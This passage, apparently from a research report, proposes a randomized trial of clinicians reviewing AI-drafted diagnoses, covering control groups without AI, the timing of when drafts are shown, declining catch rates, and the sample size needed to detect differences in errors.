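The trial should randomly assign some clinicians to work without AI, preferably over the same period as the others. This would avoid the fixed order that complicates the results of Jabbour and colleagues. Within the routing group, the trial could randomly vary whether clinicians see the draft immediately or only after recording their own diagnosis. It should also run long enough to show whether the catch rate falls as reviews become routine.

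Measuring retained accuracy alone would not require such a trial, but detecting differences in final errors requires many patients. A trial would need about 1,750 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 14 and 27.5 errors per 1,000, the totals at catch rates of 80% and 50%. That calculation treats patients as independent, but one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the actual trial would need more patients and enough clinicians in every group.
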